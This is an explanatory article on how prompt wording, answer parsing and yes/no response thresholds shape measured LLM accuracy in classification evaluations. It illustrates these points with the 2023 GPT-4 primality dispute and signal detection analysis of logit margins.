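# How prompt wording changes measured LLM performance on yes/no classification tasks, and what this means for capability evaluations

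## What a yes/no test of a language model measures

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and produces a likely continuation, one piece at a time. Many people use these models to classify text by asking yes/no questions, such as whether an email is a scam or whether a doctor's note mentions an allergy. To measure how well this works, an evaluator collects inputs with known answers, asks the model the question about each one, and counts how often it answers correctly. The score depends on both the model and the wording of the question, and a different wording can produce a very different score. Companies and governments nevertheless treat the score as evidence of what the model can do.

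In an invented example, a bakery wants to separate complaints from its other messages. One message reads, "The cake arrived on Tuesday. The party was on Sunday." The bakery could ask the model, "Is this customer complaining? Answer Yes or No." The model might well answer No, since the message contains no angry words or demands. The bakery could also ask, "What went wrong for this customer, if anything?" and file the message as a complaint whenever the reply names a problem. The same model might reply that the cake came two days late. The first prompt is a direct question, which asks for the verdict itself. The second is a reframing, which asks a different question whose answer determines the verdict.

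One message is weak evidence, because the second wording might also lead the model to report problems in notes from contented customers. The bakery would then miss fewer complaints but get more false ones. To check, it needs messages with and without complaints, and a way to count each kind of error.

### Counting the answers

In a binary classification task, such as sorting messages into complaints and everything else, the model must say which of two classes each input belongs to. The fixed text around each message is the prompt template, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) describes as a pre-written format into which the evaluator inserts each test item. Two templates that pose the same task on the same items are prompt variants.

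Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate this kind of test with Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The natural way to find out is to show him some of each and compare his verdicts with what the testers already know. The mixture matters because if every vase were genuine, Kevin could get full marks by calling them all genuine.

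Two rates describe a model's answers on a yes/no test. The hit rate is the share of true cases (those where Yes is correct) to which the model answers yes. The false-alarm rate is the share of false cases to which it answers yes. Medical researchers call the hit rate sensitivity. They call the share of false cases to which the model answers no specificity, which equals one minus the false-alarm rate. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of test items that are true cases, so it describes the test rather than the model.

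Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Writing H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate:

accuracy = b × H + (1 − b) × (1 − F)

Because b appears in the formula, accuracy can change when the mix of items changes, even if the model treats each kind of item exactly as before. Balanced accuracy removes the base rate by giving the two classes equal weight:

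balanced accuracy = (H + (1 − F)) / 2

The difference is easiest to see in a model that answers yes to everything, whatever the input.

| Test set of 100 items | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 true, 50 false | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 90 true, 10 false | 100% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| 100 true | 100% | undefined | 100% | undefined |

The model is equally useless in all three rows. The test in the last row contains no false cases, so no formula can produce a false-alarm rate from its data.

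Real comparisons go wrong in the same way, though less dramatically. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two automatic judges that looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 were real violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B caught 57% and passed 92%. Judge B had the higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but Judge A had the higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). A judge that never reported a violation would have had an accuracy of 91.7% on this set, higher than either.

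Balanced accuracy can still hide a model's leaning towards one answer. A model that is right on 70% of true cases and 70% of false cases scores 70%. A model that leans heavily towards yes, and is right on every true case but only 40% of false ones, gets the same score. For this reason, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses the lower of the two class accuracies instead of their average. The first model would then score 70% and the second 40%. The paper also found that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models still have extreme leanings, some towards yes and others towards no.

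Even among one company's models, some favour yes and others favour no. *RELIC* (2025) tested whether models could recognise which strings belong to a language when given its grammar in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini did much better on strings that belonged, while GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did better on strings that did not. On the longest strings, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini answered yes nearly every time. GPT-4.1-nano's balanced accuracy over the whole test was 54.1%, close to the 50% expected from always giving the same answer or guessing at random.

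It is therefore safest to report both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Signal detection theory uses these rates to separate a model's threshold for saying yes from its discrimination, which is its ability to tell the two classes apart. Measures such as d' and AUC quantify discrimination.

### The prime numbers of 2023

The best-known misreading of a yes/no test began with questions that researchers had designed for another purpose. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied whether a chatbot that starts with a wrong answer will then invent facts to support it. They picked 500 random primes between 1,000 and 20,000 and asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT whether each one was prime. They deliberately made the correct answer always Yes, which suited the study because a model that wrongly says No tends to offer a factorisation, which anyone can check.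 GPT-4 claimed, for instance, that 9677 is 13 × 745.

A test set that contains only primes is a poor measure of skill at primality, because a model can score well just by favouring Yes. When asked directly, GPT-4 got 374 of the 500 questions wrong. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", it got 37 wrong, so its accuracy on the same numbers rose from 25.2% to 92.6%. The added sentence may have helped GPT-4 recognise primes, or it may only have made GPT-4 more likely to answer Yes. Two companion sets, on US senators and flight connections, offer a partial check because their correct answer was always No. With the same added sentence, GPT-4's errors fell from 435 to 0 out of 500 on the senators set and from 442 to 21 out of 500 on the flights set. A general shift towards Yes would have increased those errors. The added sentence could still have shifted GPT-4 towards a different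 default answer for each topic, and ruling that out requires a set that includes both answers.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) reused the 500 primes to compare the March and June releases of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The prompt asked the models to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average reply also shrank from 821 characters to about 4, because the June version gave a verdict without the requested steps. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described the result as "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

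Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that every number on the list was prime, so the reported accuracy was only a hit rate. For *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023), they gave the same models 500 composite numbers from the same range. Each was a product of two primes, and they excluded any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not give away the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In their view, all four versions were about equally bad at the task, and the change was in the default answer.

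They also read the transcripts and found that in most cases the models did not carry out the check they described. In one, the March GPT-4 listed all the primes it would need to try as divisors of 19997, stated that none divides it, and concluded that the number is prime, without showing any division.

Chen and colleagues later revised their paper, adding 500 composites of their own to the 500 primes. On this balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 answered "composite" 98.7% of the time. It labelled 12 of the 500 primes correctly and at most one composite incorrectly, so its score was close to the 50% that a constant answer would get.

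The 84.0% for March is harder to explain, because a model that called everything prime would have scored 50%. The choice of composites probably accounts for much of the disagreement between the two studies. Chen and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from all composites in the range, and about two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that classified numbers only by their last digit, calling those composite and all others prime, would get every prime right and about 67% of the composites, for a balanced accuracy of about 84%. On Narayanan and Kapoor's harder composites, the same rule would give "prime" every time. One model could therefore have produced both results without being able to test for primality in any serious sense, although this does not show that GPT-4 followed such a rule.

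Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the drop from 97.6% to 2.4% mostly reflected a change in the model's default answer. But results on the easier composites contradict their stronger claim that the four versions were equally bad. Under this prompt, the March GPT-4 distinguished many of those composites from primes, while the June version barely did. Much of the March version's advantage depended on writing out steps. Without the instruction to think step by step, it scored 59.6% and the June version scored 51.0%. These results don't establish that the June version had lost the ability, because a model that gives nearly the same answer to every question provides very little evidence of what it could distinguish.

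Test sets in which every question has the same correct answer are still in use. *SCE* (2025), a paper on making model output more reliable, again used 500 primes, for which the correct answer is always "Yes", and paired them with made-up wrong answers that all begin with "No". Anyone could therefore sort the right answers in this set from the wrong ones by reading the first word.

### Performance, capability and elicitation

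Much of the dispute over GPT-4 arose because people used "worse" to mean different things. Measured performance is a model's score on particular inputs with a particular prompt and scoring method. For Harding and Sharadin, a capability is something the model would reliably succeed at if it "tried", a word they carefully define for machines. Elicitation is getting a model to show what it can do, using prompts, examples, tools or further training.

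Government evaluators treat the gap between performance and capability as a practical problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that without elicitation, testers may significantly underestimate a model, and its list of techniques includes prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that results from a prompt that suits a model badly are weak evidence of what the model could do with a better prompt. High scores call for as much suspicion, such as the March GPT-4's 97.6% on a list of primes.

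In a talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) asked whether a test result reflects something intrinsic to the model or is an artifact of the prompt. For yes/no tasks, we can ask more exactly why two wordings give different scores on the same inputs. A change in wording may make the model more likely to say yes, make it better at telling the cases apart, or change only how its replies are converted into scores. An evaluator also has to decide what to conclude about the model's capability if it succeeds under one wording and fails under the other.

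## How the model's output becomes a scored yes or no

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The evaluator turns those probabilities into a scored yes or no in several steps, and chooses how to do each one. Rewording a prompt can therefore change the score just because the scoring method suits the new wording better or worse.

### Reading an answer from probabilities or from text

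The model first computes a number called a logit for each token, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

In forced choice, the evaluator looks only at the label words, here Yes and No, at the point where the answer should begin. The likelier word counts as the answer. The logit margin measures how strongly the model prefers one to the other:

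logit margin = log P(Yes) − log P(No) = logit of Yes − logit of No

The sum over all tokens cancels out, so the margin doesn't depend on the combined probability the model assigns to the two words. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 give the same margin as 0.0006 and 0.0003.

The evaluator can also let the model write a reply. In the simplest method, greedy decoding, a program repeatedly runs the model and adds the most likely next token to the text until the reply ends or reaches a length limit. A parser, usually a short program that searches for particular words, then converts the reply into a label. Some evaluators instead use a second language model, called the judging model, for this step.

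Suppose the bakery asks only "Is this customer complaining?" about the late cake, and the correct answer is Yes. The model gives "The" a probability of 0.60 as the first word of its reply, "No" 0.03 and "Yes" 0.02. It replies, "The customer is unhappy that the cake came late."

| Scoring method | Basis for the label | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | No (0.03) is likelier than Yes (0.02) | No | Wrong |
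| Parser that marks unreadable replies wrong | Neither label word appears | None | Wrong |
| Parser that falls back on the closest spelling | The reply shares more letters with "Yes" | Yes | Correct |
| Judging model | The meaning of the reply | Yes | Correct |

The closest-spelling rule is correct only by chance. Almost any English sentence contains an "e" with an "s" somewhere after it, so the rule would score most unparseable replies as Yes.

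Forced choice and written answers often disagree. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared them on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where the label words are the letters A to D. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the most likely letter differed from the written choice on 51.4% of questions. Accuracy was 34.9% by forced choice and 41.0% from the written answers.

Much newer models can show larger gaps, in either direction. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited cybersecurity tests on ten models. On one multiple-choice test, Gemma-4-31B scored 45.7% from generated text and 86.6% by forced choice, while Qwen3.6-35B scored 85.9% from generated text and 59.2% by forced choice. These were extreme cases, and the median gap among the eight affected models was 2.8 points.

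### Prompts that do not name the labels

Prompt wording affects how well each scoring method works. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts on three tasks. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-2-13B, all from 2023 or 2024, each in a base version (trained only to continue text) and an instruction-tuned version.

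The two-class task was SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as the label words. A typical minimal prompt gives the sentence followed by "All in all, the film was" for the model to continue. The instruction prompts describe the task and name both labels. The parser accepted a reply only if it contained exactly one of the label words. The table gives mean accuracy over the ten prompts, with the standard deviation in brackets.

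| Model | Scoring | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | Forced choice | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | Generated text | 4.1% (3.6) | 72.7% (21.3) |
| Llama-3.2-3B base | Forced choice | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |
| Llama-3.2-3B base | Generated text | 1.2% (1.6) | 64.3% (10.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruction-tuned | Generated text | 14.2% (15.4) | 91.3% (1.3) |

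Random guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 4.1% means that most replies contained no usable label. This is unsurprising, since a word like "great" is a natural way to finish "the film was". The base Llama-3.1-8B gave "positive" and "negative" a combined probability of only 2.5% on average under the minimal prompts, compared with 53% under the instruction prompts.

Forced choice can be accurate even when both label words are unlikely, because the margin between them can still carry plenty of information. Under the minimal prompts in Pecher and colleagues' experiments, the base Llama-3.2-3B gave its label words a combined probability of 0.8%, and forced choice was still right 82.6% of the time. This counts against their argument that forced choice at such low probabilities is close to random. Low probabilities are still a useful warning, since the prompts that gave the label words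 above-average probability also had the higher accuracy in every comparison.

Naming the labels did not always help. With instruction prompts, the base Llama-3.2-3B lost five points when scored by forced choice, and its results varied more from prompt to prompt. Llama-2-13B also did worse on SST-2, and all three base models did worse on a task with four news topics. When it had to write its answer, the base Llama-2-13B almost never produced a usable label, scoring 3.2% with minimal prompts and 0.2% with instructions.

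Worked examples had equally mixed effects. Pecher and colleagues added two examples per class to the minimal prompts. When scored by forced choice, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B rose from 84.8% to 95.1%, and its standard deviation fell from 4.0 to 0.4. The same change lowered the base Llama-3.2-3B from 82.6% to 56.6%. Adding examples to the instruction prompts for SST-2 barely changed any base model's average label probabilities. This is odd, and the examples may never have reached the models in those runs.

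To find where in the model the minimal prompts reduced performance, Pecher and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the correct label from a model's internal activations. Probes on the middle layers did well under both kinds of prompt, but accuracy fell towards chance in the last layers. The researchers conclude that the models can solve the task internally but fail when producing the output.

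The middle-layer result supports part of this by showing that the activations contain the needed information whichever prompt the model receives. It doesn't show that the model uses that information, since the researchers trained the probe on labelled examples. The fall in probe accuracy in the last layers is harder to accept. Apart from a rescaling, the logits are weighted sums of the final layer's activations, so a linear probe with the right weights could match the model's forced-choice accuracy, which was often well above chance. The fall may reflect how the researchers fitted the probes more than any loss of information.

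### Replacing a fixed rule with a judging model

If scoring causes much of the variation between prompts, a scoring method that can handle any phrasing of an answer should remove that variation. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flaw or Artifact?* with twelve prompt templates, six benchmarks and seven models: four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

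The largest difference was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options. When the researchers scored Gemma-2-9B by the likelihood of each option, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model wrote its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared them with the answer key, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when every template puts the models in the same order, also rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

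Hua and colleagues also state that Gemma-2's accuracy varied by 0.17 under the judging model, which is inconsistent with that standard deviation. Twelve scores with a given range vary least when one sits at each end and the other ten sit in the middle:

smallest possible standard deviation = range / √24 = 0.17 / 4.9 ≈ 0.035

This is seven times the reported value. A range of 0.017 would fit, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place.

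Likelihood scoring may have done so badly because of the templates. Some ask for a sentence such as "I have chosen option [choice]", and some number the options instead of lettering them. Replies in these formats wouldn't start with a letter from A to D, so a scorer that compares the likelihoods of those letters as the first word could easily produce accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing.

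On this benchmark, the experiment changed two things at once, replacing probabilities with written replies and a fixed rule with a judging model. A good fixed rule may be enough to score written replies. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rank correlation was 0.96 whether the researchers used the judging model or a program that recognises equivalent expressions. A judging model also has its own prompt, and *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that evaluators need to measure how sensitive the model is to that prompt.

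ARC-Challenge was also a favourable case. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test, the rank correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human graders then checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each multiple-choice benchmark under all twelve templates. The result was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Correctness therefore still depended on the template for almost half of the GPQA questions, even with human grading. Average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change, as long as the gains and losses roughly cancel.

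### Unreadable replies to yes/no questions

None of the six benchmarks was a yes/no task. The closest test of scoring on such a task is *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026), which rescored the same replies from five small open models under different rules. The models judged whether industrial parts in photographs from the MMAD benchmark were defective, choosing between "(A) Yes" and "(B) No".

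When MMAD's official scorer can't find an option letter in a reply, it picks the option whose spelling is closest to the reply. It recorded one reply, "The object is a nail," as Yes and marked it correct. Over all 1,670 items, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% and Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% under this rule, compared with 44.4% and 52.2% when unreadable replies were marked wrong. The other three models answered with clear option letters, and their scores were identical under both rules.

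Neither rule scored the unreadable replies accurately. Human readers examined 110 of them and found that the model had chosen an option in only 23%, yet the closest-spelling rule marked 72% correct. Marking them all wrong undercounted correct answers, because 17% gave the correct answer in words, for example "No." without the letter.

Suppose a test has 100 true and 100 false cases. In each class, the model gives 60 correct answers, 20 wrong answers and 20 replies that the parser can't read. The error rates then depend on how the evaluator treats the unreadable replies.

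| Treatment of unreadable replies | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Count as Yes | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Count as No | 60% | 20% | 70% |
| Leave out | 75% | 25% | 75% |

Counting unreadable replies as Yes raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, as a model's own bias towards Yes would. Hasan and Lwowski found this default in the scorer for POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models report objects that are not in a picture. The default's effect there was at most 2.5 points because nearly all replies were readable.

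A parser can also favor one answer without an explicit default. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked twelve models yes/no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production. The original parser had more patterns for "no" than for "yes" and checked for "no" first, so it tended to count hedged replies as No. A version that treated the two answers alike reclassified 1,643 of about 76,000 replies from No to Yes.

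Large models also give unreadable replies. In Temkit's final data, 7.1% of all replies had no clear label, compared with 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, which often answered that the verdict depended on something. The share of such replies also changed with the context, from 9.7% when the model saw an item alone to 6.3% when the item followed a run of mostly negative answers. Different prompts can therefore lose different numbers of replies, which makes their scores hard to compare.

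Leaving out replies that the parser can't read can greatly inflate a model's score. On one cybersecurity task, Berriche and colleagues found that the official parser could read only two of Gemma-4-31B's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, so the benchmark's formula gave the model 100%. Counting all 1,000 answers gave it 0.2%.

### Answers that come after reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The evaluator then learns very little from forced choice at the start of the reply, because the model starts reasoning there and gives its answer much later. The parser has to find the final answer in a long text that may mention both options several times.

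Hasan and Lwowski found that the rule for extracting the answer can affect the score even when every reply contains a readable answer. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking tended to repeat the list of options in its reasoning. Eleven of MMAD's released scoring scripts take the last option letter in the text, and two take the first. The same replies scored 78.4% with the last letter and 68.9% with the first.

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, suggest a way to make forced choice usable again. They give the model its original prompt and its full reasoning, add "Answer:", and read the model's probability for each option at that point. On MMLU, this scored 1.2 to 5.0 points higher than the best parser for each model, across five open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. It also put Qwen3-32B ahead of Qwen3-14B, which had scored higher with parsers. The method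 needs an extra run of the model, and the new answer sometimes contradicts the one stated in the reasoning.

Length limits and stopping rules can also cut a reply off before the answer. Berriche and colleagues examined one benchmark whose script ended each reply at the first line break, which came before Qwen3.6-35B had finished reasoning. Removing that rule, allowing long enough replies and stripping out the reasoning raised the model's score by 85.9 points. Another script limited replies to five tokens, below the minimum that GPT-5.4's provider accepted, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3% because the script counted letters in the error messages as answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

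### Clear answers that are wrong

Parsing errors don't explain every score difference between two wordings, because on many yes/no tasks there is little for a better parser to fix. *M-GATE* (2026), which asks models yes/no questions about grammar in many languages, needed a second model to interpret fewer than 2% of replies. In *ScopeBench* (2026), whose four tasks include one with Yes or No answers, 17 of 21 models gave no unreadable replies.

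Differences between prompts can also remain after unreadable replies are excluded. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared three prompts for sorting documents into 16 categories. Mistral 7B gave unreadable replies for 2,771 of 38,377 documents. Excluding these documents raised its accuracy by about three points under every prompt, but the prompts kept the same ranking, and the gap between two of them grew from 2.4 to 2.9 points.

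No parser could have corrected the errors of the June 2023 GPT-4, because its short replies called almost every number composite. A judging model would have read those replies correctly and marked the same ones wrong. To explain such errors, an evaluator needs to know whether the model gave No a lower probability on the primes than on the composites.

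## The answer threshold and the ability to tell cases apart

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 may have called almost every number composite because it couldn't tell primes from composites, or because it needed far more evidence to answer "prime" than to answer "composite". Evaluators can use signal detection theory to distinguish these explanations. The theory grew out of work on radar, where operators had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or noise.

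### Evidence and threshold

Suppose the bakery's model scores each message by how much it resembles a complaint. Complaints score higher on average, but the two groups' scores overlap because some complaints are mild and some satisfied customers mention a problem. The model answers Yes whenever the score is above its threshold. With a lower threshold, it catches more complaints but also flags more messages that aren't complaints. It can catch more complaints without more false alarms only if its scores separate the two groups better.

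The simplest version of the theory assumes that the evidence in each class follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the same spread in both. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d' (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures discrimination. The criterion c is the threshold's position, measured from the midpoint between the averages. A model with a positive c leans towards No, and one with a negative c leans towards Yes.

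Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are then:

H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

An evaluator usually knows H and F and wants to work backwards. The function z reverses Φ, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Applying it to both equations, then subtracting or averaging them, gives:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

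AUC is another measure of discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case has more evidence in its favour than a randomly chosen false case, so 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means a perfect ranking. The difference between two such cases has an average of d' and a standard deviation of √2, which gives:

AUC = Φ(d'/√2)

The table shows results for a model with d' = 2 on a test with equal numbers of true and false cases. Only the threshold changes from row to row.

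| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 99.4% | 69.1% | 65% | 0.92 |
| 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 65% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 51% | 0.92 |

In the last row, the model's accuracy is close to chance, but it would still rank the true case above the false one in 92% of true-false pairs. If a new prompt moved c from 3 to 0, accuracy would rise by 33 points even though the model would be no better at telling the cases apart.

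The June GPT-4 called 12 of 500 primes and about one of 500 composites "prime". The formulas then give a d' of about 0.9 and a c of about 2.4, so the model had an extreme threshold for answering "prime" and perhaps some ability to tell primes from composites. But the estimate of d' depends on a few answers. If GPT-4 had called four composites "prime" instead of one, d' would have been about 0.4.

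When a model gives the same answer to every item, both rates are 0 or both are 1, and z is infinite. Researchers often adjust the counts slightly to avoid this. For example, *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of human perception, adds 0.5 to the count. The adjustment makes d' finite, but the answers still don't show whether the model can tell the cases apart.

### Where the simple formulas mislead

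The threshold that gives the highest accuracy depends on the base rate. If 90% of items are true cases, a model with d' = 2 is most accurate at c = −1.1. Moving there from c = 0 raises its accuracy from 84% to 93% but lowers its balanced accuracy from 84% to 72%. Leaning towards one answer is therefore not always a mistake. But *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of models that assess building damage, warns that on a test with many severe cases, a model that becomes readier to call damage severe can become more accurate even if it gets worse at telling cases apart.

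The assumption of equal spread can also fail. According to *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, the evidence in human detection tasks often varies more when the target is present. Suppose the false cases have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the true cases have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula gives a d' of 1.33 with the threshold at 0 and 2.17 with the threshold at 2.5, although the evidence is the same.

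Language models can depart from equal spread by more than this. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on trivia questions, using the probability of each answer as evidence that it was correct. The ratio of the two spreads can be estimated from a slope that equals 1 when the spreads are equal. The slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, compared with about 0.67 in the example above. That task was judging whether an answer was right, so the exact figures may not carry over to yes/no classification.

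An evaluator with access to a model's probabilities can avoid much of this trouble by using the logit margin as the evidence. Under forced choice, the model answers Yes when the margin is above zero, so zero is the threshold. The evaluator can calculate the AUC by comparing the margins of true and false cases, without assuming that the margins follow bell curves or have equal spreads. This works even if the model answers Yes to every case.

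### A model that always answered YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied such a model in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They used 600 short arguments, based on 30 patterns of logical deduction in 20 subject areas. Each argument came with one conclusion that follows from its premises and one that doesn't, for 1,200 items in total. The two conclusions differ by a single edit. In 527 cases the edit reverses a claim, for example by adding or removing a "not". Other edits swap two things, such as which of two pieces of software had passed its tests. The prompt asked whether the conclusion follows from the premises and requested a one-word answer, YES or NO.

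Qwen3-0.6B, an open model from 2025 with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 items, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to 503 further false conclusions that the researchers had generated by fixed rules. Changing the order of the two options made no difference.

The model's logit margins, however, were usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887. A probe on the model's internal activations separated the two better, with an AUC of 0.964. For each of the 30 deduction patterns, the researchers trained the probe on the other 29 and tested it on the one left out, so it couldn't succeed just by memorising the patterns.

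The answers contained none of this information because every margin was above zero, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above. In the worked example's terms, c was about −6, far beyond anything in the table, so even the least convincing conclusion out of 1,200 gets a YES.

A model may separate valid from invalid conclusions without reasoning from the premises, because a false conclusion can sound odd by itself, especially if someone has inserted a "not". When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe of the model's activations still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the right premises. Some false conclusions used the same words as the true one with the roles swapped, and for these the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The activations therefore contained information about logical validity, but much of the overall signal came from plausibility.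 Plausibility may also explain much of the signal in the logit margin, for which the researchers report no such control.

### Three ways to raise the score

If a badly placed threshold was the main problem, moving it should raise accuracy. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 deduction patterns and tested it on the thirtieth, again rotating so that each pattern was held out once. The fitted threshold was about 2.93, which means an answer counts as YES only if the model gives YES more than about 19 times the probability of NO. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%.

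Signal detection theory predicts almost exactly this result. An AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a d' of 1.71, and the best possible accuracy at that d' is about 80%. The new threshold therefore came close to the highest accuracy that any threshold on the margin could achieve. A simpler rule, which set the threshold at the median margin so that half of the items received a YES, did equally well. To use it, the researchers only needed to know that half of the conclusions were valid, not which ones.

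Adding worked examples to the prompt had a similar effect. With four examples, Qwen3-0.6B answered YES and NO about equally often, and its accuracy rose to 81.4% on 1,120 items. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. The AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the model could already tell the cases apart almost as well without the examples. Someone who saw only its answers could easily have concluded that it had learned the task from the four examples.

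Villuri and colleagues say the examples "predominantly" recentred the threshold. The rank correlation between the margins with and without examples was 0.79, so the examples also changed the order of many items. These changes in order made little difference to overall discrimination because the gains and losses nearly cancelled.

When the model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering, its accuracy reached 90.2%. The best fitted threshold on the original margins gave only 81.0%, so the reasoning must have improved the evidence behind the answer rather than only shifting the threshold. The original probe had an accuracy of 89.8%, so the reasoning may have helped the model use information already in its activations. It may also have produced new information, and the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

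### The same threshold problem across 90 prompts

A result from one model under one prompt might not generalize, so Villuri and colleagues tested five models under every combination of three phrasings, four pairs of label words and two option orders, for a total of 120 configurations. The models were Qwen3-0.6B, 4B and 8B, Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and SmolLM2-1.7B. In 90 of these configurations, the labels were words with a relevant meaning, such as YES and NO.

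In these 90 configurations, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero in either direction (rank correlation −0.93). Once the average was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was near 50% however good the model was. This is partly arithmetic, since a large enough offset makes a model give the same answer every time. More informatively, the AUC of the margins usually changed much less than accuracy did, varying two to eight times less depending on the model.

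The correction also removed most of the differences in accuracy between prompts. For Qwen3-4B, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts fell from 10.7 percentage points to 2.2 after the researchers fitted a threshold for each configuration. Most of this model's apparent sensitivity to wording therefore came from changes in how readily it answered yes.

SmolLM2-1.7B is an exception to the claim that wording mainly moves the threshold. Its margin AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.82 across configurations, so its ability to tell cases apart varied widely. Even for the other models, an evaluator needs to check the AUC before attributing a difference between prompts to the threshold.

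An evaluator also can't reuse one threshold for every prompt. When Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold on one phrasing and used it on another with a similar offset, accuracy was between 77% and 83%. Accuracy was between 63% and 75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

In the Qwen3 family, the offset toward YES seems to come from pretraining rather than from the training that turns a base model into an agreeable assistant. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero and answered YES nearly every time. The base version of Qwen3-4B had almost no offset, so the offset seems to shrink in larger models, although two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

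### When a new threshold does not help

The other 30 configurations used arbitrary labels. The prompt told the model to answer B if the conclusion followed and A if it didn't. With one option order, Qwen3-4B's margin AUC fell to 0.03, meaning the model preferred the "valid" label more strongly for the invalid conclusion in 97% of pairs. The model could distinguish the two kinds of conclusion but had the labels the wrong way round. Moving the threshold left its accuracy at about 50%, because a threshold can't reverse a ranking.

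Under the original YES/NO prompt, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 84.8%, below the 93.2% of the smaller Qwen3-4B. Of Qwen3-8B's 1,200 written replies, 113 contained neither YES nor NO, and the researchers counted these as wrong. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the readable replies and 94.3% under forced choice, so its apparent disadvantage came from the unreadable replies, not from its threshold or its ability to tell cases apart.

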